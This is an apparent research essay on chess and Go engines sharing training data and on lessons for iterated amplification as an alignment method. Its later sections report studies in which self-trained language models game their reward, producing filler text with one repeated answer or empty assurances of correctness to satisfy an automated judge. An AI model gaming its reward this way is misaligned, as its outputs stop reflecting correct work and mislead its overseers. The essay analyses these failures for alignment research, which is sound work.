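KataGo's recent use of outside networks and data is better documented. On 22 March 2026, KataGo's developers published a network from an outside researcher known as hzy, supported by the company ZhiziGo. The network had learned mostly from KataGo's own public data, using a new method of adjusting its parameters, and it became the strongest network with a reliable rating in KataGo's run. On 8 April, the developers began using a larger network from hzy and ZhiziGo to play KataGo's training games, and they accepted the additional data used to train it.

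KataGo's games had trained an outside network, and a successor to that network now plays the games KataGo learns from. Because of this shared origin, the exchange adds less independent judgement than games from an unrelated network would. The additional data from hzy and ZhiziGo might add more, depending on how they produced it.

### What borrowing did to strength

Stockfish's developers test each new network in public matches against the current one. These matches include many games, but the two networks often differ in more than their training data. The table gives the main results, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the developers stated the confidence level.

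| Change | Match | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's data instead of Stockfish's, June 2021 | 10,000 short games | 3.6 ± 3.3 |
| The same | 10,000 longer games | 2.7 ± 2.4 |
| Leela's T80 data added, December 2022 | 25,000 positions searched per move | 4.7 ± 3.1 |
| Games from shuffled starting positions added | 10,000 games of Fischer random chess | 16.2 ± 2.5 |
| The same | 10,000 games of double Fischer random chess | 40.9 ± 3.0 |

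The June 2021 matches come closest to a controlled test of Leela's evaluations, and they show a gain of only about 3 Elo. JWmer, who trained the network, forgot to include a planned adjustment to the scale of the scores (*Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, 2021), so the data might have produced a larger gain with better settings. The high draw rate, 88 percent in the longer games, also narrowed the difference.

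In December 2022, Xu added Leela's new data and removed many older positions in which one of the two best moves was a capture. The new network's gain could have come from either change or from the extra training. It led by about 3 Elo, judging by the win and loss counts in two public matches of more than 30,000 games each. Those matches stopped once the new network had passed the test, which tends to exaggerate a gain slightly. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-60fa44e376d9.nnue* records a later network that became the default with no new data. Its training used more heavily filtered positions and skipped the first 28 half-moves of each game, so choosing positions well can evidently improve a network too.

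The biggest gains were in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and double Fischer random, which shuffles each side separately. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* attributes both gains to adding games from such positions, which Stockfish itself had generated. Training on a few billion ordinary positions from a strong teacher had left room for a 41-point improvement on these shuffled positions.

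Adding more data from the same source soon yields little improvement. In March 2022, the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk estimated in *Leela data worth +20 elo* that the then-current network needed about 4 billion positions to avoid overfitting, and that more would add perhaps 2 or 3 Elo. Stockfish's networks have grown since, so his estimate doesn't show that 100 billion positions are too many today. A forum member replying to Schröder (2021) in *NNUE* credited nearly all of Stockfish's recent progress to better training software.

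Data that makes one engine strong can suit another badly. Dietrich Kappe trained small networks for alpha-beta search on evaluations from Bad Gyal, a Leela-type network. Replying to Birchfield (2021), in *Leela data publicly available for use*, Kappe described adding roughly 250 million positions from Bad Gyal's self-play training games to 300 million positions from games played to train the small networks. The addition gained perhaps 10 Elo. A network trained only on the self-play positions was about 80 Elo weaker than one trained only on the other positions. When Kappe used only the evaluations and not the game results, the difference shrank to 20 Elo.

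Kappe suspected that random moves in self-play games made the results unreliable as labels, since one blunder can reverse the result and mislabel every earlier position. Kappe's test was informal, and the data didn't exactly match the networks, but it suggests that game results can be worse labels than a good engine's evaluations.

One engine author, replying to Corbit (2020) in *Dangerous turn*, reported poor results from training on several engines' combined evaluations. This is probably because engines use different scales, so a score of +1 from one may mean the same as +1.5 from another.

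Smaller projects probably gain much more from borrowing data than Stockfish did. McMonigle wrote in 2021 that the developers of Igel and RubiChess had put great effort into networks trained only on their own engines' evaluations, and that neither had come close to the network Vieri trained with Stockfish's. But an engine can play well without borrowed evaluations. In the forum discussion *NNUE*, Seer's developer said that Seer was among the top 15 engines after training on one old graphics card, and that Koivisto was among the top ten after training on its own games. Another participant disputed whether engines at Seer's level counted as competitive.

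None of these tests compares two otherwise identical networks trained on the same positions, one with labels from Leela and the other with labels from Stockfish. That comparison would measure how much another engine's evaluations help, separately from its positions.

### Tournament rules and the case for open data

Engine authors have argued less about these effects than about originality. By November 2018, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) had an originality rule that divided a neural-network engine into its training code, its network and the program that runs the network. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 14 starts this Monday* explains that at least two of the three had to be unique to the engine. One entrant, Deus X, failed this test.

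When NNUE spread, TCEC added a guideline that an engine's own search or evaluation should generate all the training data for such a network. Corbit was already criticizing TCEC's ban on Stockfish data in October 2020, although people often associate the guideline with 2021. In the same discussion, Madeleine Birchfield pointed out that TCEC allowed the engine AllieStein to learn from Leela's data. Birchfield also argued, in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*, that the text was a non-binding guideline for a single cup event and was not in the event rules. Others treated it as binding. Leela Chess Zero's *Jumping on the NNUE bandwagon* (2021), an April Fools' post about an invented engine, joked that the engine qualified because it had followed the rule.

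Stockfish switched to Leela's data that June. Birchfield (2021) reported in *TCEC has removed its NNUE Guidelines* that TCEC had deleted the guideline by 22 October 2021. Stockfish has kept competing with networks trained on Leela's data, and it won Season 29, its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. TCEC therefore no longer seems to bar engines for learning from another engine's evaluations.

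Supporters of the restriction wanted to keep engines distinct. In *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20*, Haworth and Hernandez (2021) warned of a "loss of engine identity" if several engines used the same network code and differed only in their data. In *NNUE*, Grant (2021), who wrote the engine Ethereal, supported TCEC's rules and found the reuse of other people's games and code boring. But Grant expected the rules to hurt some honest authors and reward dishonest ones. Organisers can't easily tell from a finished network where its training data came from.

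Lc0's developers took the opposite view. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) welcomed Stockfish's new network on the day of the switch and presented it as the first result of cooperation between the projects. The developers had published Leela's data under the Open Database License so that everyone, including rivals, could use it. Chris Whittington went further in the 2020 forum dispute and denied that anybody could own data from chess games.

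Some engine authors now publish their own data. *Stoofvlees Training Data* contains positions produced for Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Stoofvlees, which won the world computer championships of 2023 and 2024. It also includes seven months of converted Leela data for experiments with mixed data, though this doesn't mean the championship versions were trained on Leela data.

### Fat Fritz 2

The best-known legal dispute over borrowing concerned software, and we can learn little about training data from its outcome. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2 as the new number one chess engine. In Lichess' *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, several open-source chess organisations replied that it was Stockfish with a different network and minimal other changes. ChessBase had trained that network itself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the original Fat Fritz evaluated the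 first training positions, and Stockfish's search was then used to refine the network.

Stockfish's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), allows anyone to sell modified versions if they give customers the licence text and the source code, so that customers can change and share the program too. Two leading Stockfish developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued ChessBase in Munich for failing to do this with Fat Fritz 2 and another product, Houdini 6. The court first heard the case on 4 July 2022, as Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* reports. ChessBase's chief executive, Matthias Wüllenweber, told Lichess that the packaging had always described the product as based on Stockfish.

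The two sides settled that November. ChessBase admitted breaking the licence and agreed not to distribute Stockfish until 7 November 2023. ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reports that each side paid its own legal costs. Stockfish's developers explained that they sought no damages, but that ChessBase had to appoint a compliance officer and release its future networks for Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible licence.

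The complaint against ChessBase would have been the same if the company had trained its network entirely on its own data. Stockfish's use of Leela's evaluations is lawful because Lc0 permits it, but that permission does not affect whether the two engines now make the same mistakes.

### When two engines agree

People often check one engine's judgement against another's, and TCEC has built this check into its rules. Under the Season 20 rules that Birchfield reprinted, a game could end as a draw from move 35 onwards if both engines kept their evaluations within 0.15 pawns of equality for five moves each, without a capture or a pawn move. Two engines that overlooked the same slow winning plan would satisfy this rule.

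The value of agreement depends on how often the engines are wrong together. Suppose each engine has the same chance *ε* of wrongly answering whether a position is winning, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{\varepsilon^2+\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2(1-\rho)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$$

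The numerator is the chance that both are wrong, and the denominator is the chance that they agree. With an error rate of 10 percent each, the results are:

| Correlation of errors, *ρ* | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

A second opinion cuts the risk by a factor of eight if the engines' errors are independent, but by less than half if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The engines also agree more often as the correlation rises, so a user who doesn't know about the shared training would probably become more confident.

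Nobody has published this correlation for Stockfish and Leela, before or after Stockfish began to learn from Leela's data. The earlier record offers only a rough baseline. Haworth and Hernandez noted that in the 100-game TCEC final of early 2021, a few months before the switch, the two engines' evaluations differed dramatically in four games, all of which helped Stockfish win a pair of games. Repeating that comparison today would reveal little about the effect of shared data, because both engines have also become more accurate, and accurate engines agree more often simply by both being right.

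Testing whether the two engines share mistakes requires positions whose correct answers come from neither engine. Tablebases provide such answers for endings, and Sadmine and colleagues' endgame study, described earlier, already ran both engines on the same endings. A researcher could count the positions where both engines fail and compare that with the number expected by chance. Endings would probably understate how often the engines share mistakes. Xu used tablebases to correct Leela's labels in those positions, so Leela's mistakes were less likely to pass to Stockfish there than in the middlegame.

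The engines still search differently, which should preserve some independence. Alpha-beta search readily finds short forced mates that Lc0 can miss, however similar their networks are. If both engines find a forced win, anyone can check it by playing through the moves. If they agree that one side is slightly better in a blocked position, where neither search reaches a decisive event, their agreement deserves less trust because it depends mostly on the related networks.

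Training engines on separate data would not guarantee their independence either. With some adaptation by a human player, the ring attack on KataGo also worked against Leela Zero and other Go engines. Engines with the same kind of network and self-play training can develop the same weakness independently. A high correlation between Stockfish and Leela would therefore not prove that borrowing caused it. Researchers would need to compare the results with those of Stockfish networks trained before June 2021.

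### A hidden connection in the searchless chess study

DeepMind's searchless chess study shows how easily a link between engines' training data escapes notice. The study trained a transformer on scores from Stockfish 16's 50-millisecond searches, then compared it with several engines, including Leela Chess Zero with its T82 network. Stockfish 16's own network had learned partly from Leela's evaluations. Some of the transformer's knowledge therefore came from Leela, so the comparison was not the independent test of Stockfish's knowledge against Leela's that it appears to be.

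Suppose Leela overrates a blocked position by 0.3. In late 2022, Xu's training method began with a target based entirely on the evaluation and gradually shifted to three-quarters evaluation and one-quarter game result. Even if the game results were right, the final target would still be about 0.22 too high. A short search that couldn't break the blockade would return much the same value, and the transformer would learn it. If Lc0's T82 had kept the original error, it and the transformer would favour the same side, and their agreement would look like confirmation from two separate systems.

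This ancestry doesn't undermine the study's tournament ratings, because the rules of chess decided those games. The puzzles are a little less independent, since Lichess uses Stockfish to find and check their solutions, but most solutions are forced lines that other engines can verify. The ancestry matters more for measures such as how closely the transformer's evaluations match an engine's. A close match would show that the transformer had copied successfully, but a match with Leela would add little evidence that its evaluations were right.

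### The comparison with model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also damage it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare material and eventually produced narrow, repetitive text, which the researchers called model collapse. Keeping a tenth of the original data in every round greatly reduced the damage.

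A simple case shows how the loss happens. Take a bell-shaped distribution of numbers, draw *n* samples, fit a new bell curve to them, and draw the next samples from that. A standard way of fitting slightly underestimates the spread, so on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k+1}^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_k^2$$

where *σ*² is the variance. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls to 37 percent of its original value after 100 rounds and to 5 percent after 300. Extreme values stop appearing, and nothing in later rounds can bring them back.

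Later work found that this outcome depends on how people use the data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that, in a linear model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's new data replaced the old. When the new data was added to the old instead, the error never exceeded about 1.6 times its first-round value. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that selecting generated examples with a good enough checker could also prevent the decline.

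Chess and Go engines have become much stronger by training for hundreds of rounds on games they generated themselves. Keeping original data can't be the general explanation for this improvement, because AlphaGo Zero never had human games to keep and trained only on its recent self-play games.

The usual explanation is that search improves the labels and game results correct them. The training records support at least part of this. Search gives the policy a better target than its own first choice, whereas Shumailov and colleagues' models learned from text that nobody had improved. ELF OpenGo's early trouble with premature resignations also shows that training can go wrong when game results depend on the network's own judgment.

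Stockfish's progress since 2021 is weak evidence for or against this explanation, because it didn't come from repeated self-training. Stockfish kept getting stronger even though Xu's 2023 recipe began with 400 passes over the data that gave no weight to game results, only to evaluations. But those evaluations came from Leela, whose own training had used game results. Leela also wasn't learning from Stockfish in return, so errors couldn't compound over repeated rounds. Stockfish's first ten months with neural networks are more relevant, since later networks learned from earlier ones, but their training used both search and game results.

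Game results can also fail to correct a wrong evaluation. Leela played both sides of the games in its data, so a result can confirm its misjudgement, as happened with KataGo and ring-shaped groups. Stockfish, trained on that data, could then learn both the wrong evaluation and the result that seems to support it.

Ratings also can't show whether engines have avoided the early stage of collapse, in which models lose rare cases. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones resembles such a loss, because these rings rarely came up in its self-play games. But there is no evidence that earlier versions handled the rings correctly and later ones stopped doing so, so a failure to learn is the simpler explanation. To detect a loss, developers would have to test old and new networks on a fixed set of unusual positions from outside self-play.

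Engine developers could test the explanation by running four versions of one loop from the same trained network: with search and game results, with only search, with only results, and with neither. The large chess and Go projects have not published such a comparison. KataGo now exchanges data in both directions with hzy and ZhiziGo, which partially tests shared training, but the games still use search and end with a count of the board.

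## What the engine record implies for amplification-based alignment

Iterated amplification depends on three assumptions. Consulting many copies of a model must give better answers than consulting one, without shifting them towards unintended aims. Training the next model to give such answers directly must preserve both their quality and the intended aims, or lose so little that the next round makes up for it. And the process must be efficient enough that developers would choose it over methods without these safeguards. Chess and Go engines provide a good deal of evidence about quality, some about efficiency, and very little about aims.

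### Better answers with the same aims

In chess and Go, many calls to a network clearly beat one call. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model needn't work together efficiently, because the next model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one. Engines don't test whether training works with such a small advantage, because search usually adds hundreds of Elo. Part of that gain comes from the fact that playing a move out often leads to positions that are easier to judge. But the parts of a question about economic policy may be no easier to judge than the whole.

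Engines can't show whether amplification preserves aims, because their programmers put the aim of winning into the search and the training targets. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised the general problem in a 2018 critique of the proposal. In his example, many good people each operate one small part of a computer by hand, and none of them can see what the computer is computing, so their goodness has no influence on the result. Yudkowsky concluded that a group of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole, and asked which further assumption was supposed to make the whole aligned.

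Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents can carry out a misaligned plan. He thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so the task is to build weak agents that avoid them and to combine those agents without introducing them. He thought the disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be split into parts, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. An engine is closer to Yudkowsky's example than to the system Christiano hoped to build, because its network evaluates one position at a time and its search combines the evaluations by a fixed rule.

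Playing strength is also a poor measure of alignment. Alex Mennen (2018) pointed out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people judge a Go program only by its ability to win, which mixes capability with alignment. A program could be aligned but weak if it tried to win and failed. It could also be capable but misaligned if a programmer gave MCTS a network that rates positions arbitrarily. The search would then become very good at reaching highly rated positions, whether or not they were winning.

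A Go engine whose aims drifted as its capability grew would lose games and drop in the ratings, and those losses would push it back towards winning. In an AI system that gives advice nobody can check, the same drift could look like progress. Rising Elo ratings are therefore no evidence that alignment survives repeated amplification in general.

Mennen still found the comparison useful. When AlphaGo Zero overrates a bad position, its search looks for ways to reach it but also reveals that the positions that follow it are worse than expected. Mennen argued that search therefore improves both capability and alignment, while retraining slightly worsens both because it only approximates the search. Iterated amplification can tolerate some loss in distillation as long as the next amplification repairs it.

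Amplification can fail to correct a network's errors. KataGo's network overrates rings of stones, and its search relies on that same network, so amplification repeats the error.

### How the result of a game enters training

In a game, the rules determine who won, and that result enters training in every round. In iterated amplification, the training target is whatever the person and the copies of the model conclude together. If they share a mistake that none of them notices, the next model learns it.

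Charlie Steiner raised this difference in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Steiner argued that MCTS works as amplification because the engine can evaluate future positions and because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the policy tied to actual results. Christiano replied that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Steiner later withdrew part of the comment, having missed that the proposal divides a question into smaller ones where an engine would search a tree, but Christiano's concession doesn't depend on that misunderstanding.

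Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that iterated amplification is grounded too, because at the bottom a person answers simple questions with no model to consult. Steiner accepted this for the collection of training data but noted that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, so the result carries information however bad the play is. The result of a game tests all the moves together, whereas correct answers at the bottom of amplification help only if every step above them is sound.

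Christiano's post mistakenly describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins", and the mistake affects this comparison. A rollout is a quick, rough game that a program plays from a position to the end. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts to evaluate positions, but AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value estimate instead.

AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts, which would play every simulation to the end of the game. Its simulations reach a real result only when the line being searched ends the game, which seldom happens before the late stages. The rules therefore seldom correct the search directly, and game results act mainly through training. This makes AlphaGo Zero's amplification step more like the one in iterated amplification than Christiano's post suggests, since both rely mostly on the model's own judgement. The larger difference is in distillation,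 where AlphaGo Zero's training targets include game results, which are determined by the rules rather than by a network. To get the same outside check in iterated amplification, developers would have to add outside facts to the training data, because longer consultation among copies of the model would not supply them.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs that for another 200 steps, and repeats. If running the original network longer eventually stops helping, the whole procedure stops improving too, and the developer has no outside check on whether the latest moves are better or worse. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected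 people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each of them had only a short time to work.

Engines show that a long search can settle on a wrong answer. KataGo still misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones after ten million simulations per move. But engines can't establish what people would conclude after unlimited thought.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano told Steiner that the concern about grounding partly motivated the experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. The experiments tested whether training could stay stable when nobody gave the model correct answers to the questions it was learning to answer. Christiano and colleagues chose five tasks that a program can split into parts. In each problem, the model answered questions about a given set of facts, such as a map of links between points.

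| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* repetitions of the same shuffle? | Ask about half the repetitions, then about the same number again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Ask for both values, then look up the combination | 6,000 |
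| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all entries whose six-digit binary address fits a pattern? | Fill the first open digit with 0, then with 1, and add the answers | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links separate two points? | Ask for the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a point? | Ask for a point closer to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

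To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, for example, the program queries the model for the item's position after six shuffles, queries it again for the position six shuffles later, and looks up the last shuffle in the facts. The model first learns to answer questions about two and three shuffles, which need little or no help, then about six, and finally about 13. Each training example uses only one level of splitting. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64, becoming harder whenever the model predicted at least 85 percent of its targets correctly.

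Because a second network imitated how the program split questions, training needed only thousands of queries to the program itself. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on tens of millions of correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than direct training, but used about twice as much computation per question because the amplified system had to produce each target.

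The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on questions one step easier, because several of the model's answers had to be right at once. If a model is right 99 percent of the time and each harder question needs two independent answers, accuracy falls to about 98 percent. If distillation copied every such error, 47 percent of answers would be wrong after six doublings. The losses in training were smaller than that, probably because the network learned the rule that explains most of the answers, and scattered errors don't fit that rule.

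Other parts of the set-up also helped. The model received correct answers to the most basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item. When its answers contradicted one another, the program returned a question mark instead of guessing. Sub-answers came from a copy of the model with parameters averaged over about 1,000 recent training batches, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials. KataGo averages its networks for a similar reason.

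The experiments show that repeated amplification can work without an external score when the basic facts are right and the method of splitting questions is sound. In these tasks, those two things determine the right answer. A person comparing two transit systems, an example Christiano and colleagues discuss, also has to decide how to weigh lower cost against less reliable service. That judgement can't be looked up, and the experiments didn't test it.

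The training questions must cover every sub-question that splitting produces, or the model will get no practice on some of the pieces it has to supply. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they could write down a suitable set of questions from the start, but they say that in realistic settings the designer would have to construct one. Self-play chooses an engine's training positions automatically, but it still leaves out some positions, which gives the engine blind spots.

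### Language models with an outside checker

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how the AlphaGo Zero pattern might apply to language models. Developers would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning, and repeat. Most recent experiments are simpler. The model makes many attempts at a problem and then learns from a selected subset of them.

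In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can serve the same purpose as the rules of a game. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of how the model rates the proof. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) calls its training process a variant of AlphaZero. In each round, the current model guides about ten million tree searches for proofs, and the next model trains on the successful ones.

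*Goedel-Prover* (2025) uses repeated attempts without a tree search. In each round, the current model writes 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements. The developers keep one correct proof for every statement solved, add these to the proofs from earlier rounds, and retrain the original base model on the combined set. Errors in one round's parameters therefore can't carry over directly to the next model, though they can still affect which proofs it is trained on.

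*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives exact scores for one round. A model made up to 1,000 attempts at each theorem that had no proof in its training set, then trained on the proofs it found. The table shows the share of separate test theorems the model could prove within a given number of attempts when trained with the standard method.

| Attempts per theorem | Before the round | After the round | Gain in percentage points |
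|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.0% | 40.3% | 10.3 |
| 256 | 46.05% | 52.65% | 6.6 |
| 4,000 | 55.55% | 58.55% | 3.0 |

After one round of training, the model proved more theorems with 16 attempts than it had with 64 attempts before, when it proved 38.75 percent. The gain shrank as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that much of the training helped the model find, in fewer attempts, proofs it could already find occasionally.

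Longer runs show a similar pattern. *OptProver* (2026) reports that its theorem prover improved most in the first round and less in each later one, and that long proofs were one of the remaining obstacles. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) checked answers with an exact interpreter for a small string-transformation language. The model improved every round, but the gains did not accelerate, and the original model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts.

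Engines have gone much further than this. AlphaGo Zero's initial random network could not match its final one with any feasible amount of search. But AlphaGo Zero trained for hundreds of rounds, whereas the theorem provers began as competent models and could learn only from problems they already had a reasonable chance of solving. Their progress slowed, but there is no report of accuracy collapsing in any of these experiments.

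### Language models that judge their own answers

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) removed the outside checker in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. Majority voting is a form of amplification because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, and training the model on that answer is a form of distillation.

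The method worked surprisingly well at first. On two sets of problems, the model's best scores on separate tests were about double the original model's and roughly matched those from training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model kept pace early on with one trained on the true answers, but its performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse. The model trained on the true answers kept improving, and the peak was 75 percent of its final performance.

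After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost every question. Its solutions agreed with one another, so it received nearly the highest possible reward. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or roughly half of the DAPO dataset, so training could go wrong without repeating problems.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used explicit judgements in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. A four-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems and then estimated the probability that each of its solutions was correct. Training rewarded the solutions it rated highly. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, closely tracking the accuracy achieved by training on true answers. When they continued training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of empty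 assurances that their answers must be correct.

Replacing the single judge with the average of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found ways of writing that most of the judges accepted. Giving the judge the true answer for 10 percent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and with only 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly. AlphaGo Zero similarly played some games without resignation to check its resignation rule against actual results.

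Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why training on majority votes can work at first even though many of the votes are wrong. A training step adds up adjustments from many problems. If the errors push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the adjustments from correct answers add up. Errors that push in the same direction add up too. In a large batch, the size of the error at right angles to the correct adjustment, relative to that adjustment, approaches

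$$R = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Here *ε* is the share of problems with a wrong label, and *s*ₑ and *s*₉ are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct adjustment on a single problem. The values *ρ*ₑ and *ρ*₉ measure how closely the errors and the correct adjustments, respectively, align across problems. If *ρ*ₑ is zero, *R* shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however often the labels are wrong. If 30 percent of labels are wrong and the errors are as large and as aligned as the correct adjustments, *R* settles at 0.3 however large the batch becomes.

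In five language models, Wilson and colleagues found that training steps based on majority votes pointed, on average, in the same direction as steps based on true answers. This direction was also preserved when they randomly reversed 30 percent of the true labels, but it was lost when they reversed the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct solutions and the shortest wrong ones. Training on true answers still led to better majority votes on new problems.

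An engine's ordinary mistakes differ from its blind spots in the same way. A habit that earns the collapsed language models a high reward on every problem is an extreme case of a shared error.

A training loop that grades its own outputs doesn't have to collapse quickly. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports a model for images and text that trained without outside data and was still improving in its fifth round. Its visual mathematics score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent after three rounds. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a model learned to exploit an automated judge after some early progress. Training the judge alongside the model greatly reduced the problem, but progress then levelled off, apparently at the limit of the judge's ability. Christiano's proposal likewise relies on an overseer that improves along with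 the model.

These collapses are a warning for iterated amplification, but they don't test it directly. In the proposal, a person guides each consultation and would notice a model that gave the same answer to every question, though perhaps not subtler tricks. The 2018 experiments also trained the model to imitate the amplified answers, whereas the collapsed models were trained to maximise a reward. That protection may not last, because Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications will involve learning a reward from the amplified system and training the model to maximise it.

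### Imperfect copies

Even if the amplified system gives good answers for the right reasons, the next model will be an imperfect copy of it. Yudkowsky considered this one of the proposal's main weaknesses. He found the idea promising because a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. Whether an imperfect imitation is safe depends on how it differs from the original. It might be safe if it were only slightly less clever, but if people merely couldn't tell it from the original, it might have any flaw that people can't detect.

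Distilled engines show that a small average error does not rule out serious mistakes. When DeepMind's searchless chess network lost to other programs, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder, which a test of average agreement with the search would barely detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He hoped to make it possible for a copy to be much less capable than the original without becoming misaligned, and he proposed two lines of further work.

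One is reliability amplification, which combines copies in a way that makes failures rarer. Without it, failures add up across copies as a network's mistakes do across a game. If an answer relies on a hundred copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of ruining it, the answer fails 63 percent of the time. Christiano suggested having three copies discuss each decision, propose answers and vote on them. In the best case, a bad answer wins only if at least two copies fail, which happens with probability

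$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

or about 0.03 percent when *ε* is 1 percent. This requires that sound copies can recognise one another's good answers and that a failing copy isn't much cleverer than the others. It also requires that the copies fail independently.

But copies of one network share its blind spots. If each copy has a 90 percent chance of failing on a question, a majority vote of three fails 97 percent of the time, even if the failures are independent. KataGo's errors with rings of stones and the four judges in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment both suggest that adding opinions does little to correct a shared error. Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

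The other remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. Christiano discussed three ways to do this: adversarial training, in which an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail; verification, or trying to prove that no such input exists; and transparency, or examining the model's internal workings. He wrote that if nobody could solve this problem, it would call into question whether aligned machine learning is feasible at all.

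The Go results are discouraging for adversarial training, because KataGo still lost to new attackers after nine rounds of it. Christiano partly anticipated this, noting that the world may contain failures an attacker hasn't found, however long it searches. He hoped to make the attacker's job easier by giving it a much smarter overseer and more information about the model. The attackers that beat KataGo were poor Go players, so finding attacks may not require a smart attacker.

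Verification needs an exact definition of failure. Tablebases and solvers provide one for small games, but nobody has one for advice about economic policy. Christiano suggested that the trusted overseer from one round could serve as the definition for the next, though consulting it often enough might require a lot of resources. Interpretability work on engines gives some hope for transparency. Researchers have found the layers where a chess network discards a winning move, and parts of KataGo's network that respond to rings of stones. In both cases, the researchers already knew which positions the network got wrong.

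Christiano, however, hoped to rule out only malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to cause harm. Misreading a ring of stones, as in these tests, is an ordinary mistake. He also argued that malign failures should be easier to find, because a model can only become good at causing harm through abilities it exercised during training. No chess or Go engine is known to have failed in this way, so the engine record can't test that argument.

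### The cost of competing

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if developers can afford to build a system with it, and performance-competitive if the finished system is as capable as its rivals.

A chess or Go network without search is usually hundreds of Elo weaker than the same network with search, and its rivals will use search. To compete, a model produced by iterated amplification may therefore also need amplification during use, which would increase the compute needed for each answer.

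The evidence on training is better. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, so developers can greatly reduce the computation a training loop needs. The computation needed to produce the targets also varies widely. In *Goedel-Prover*, writing the proofs for a round took 384 GPU-hours, compared with 48 for one pass of training on them. In the 2018 experiments, the amplified system made only three to ten calls per step and training reused each target about ten times, so producing the targets only doubled the computation.

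None of these figures includes the time people would spend splitting up real questions, or the work of making distillation safe, which could be substantial if finding attacks takes as much work as it did for KataGo. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the proposal fail. In 2019 Ofer, a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, put a 5 percent chance on a highly capable system taking at most twice as long to build if every distillation step had to be safe, and a 30 percent chance on it taking at most ten times as long. These are one person's guesses, and Ofer used a narrower definition of the proposal than Christiano did.

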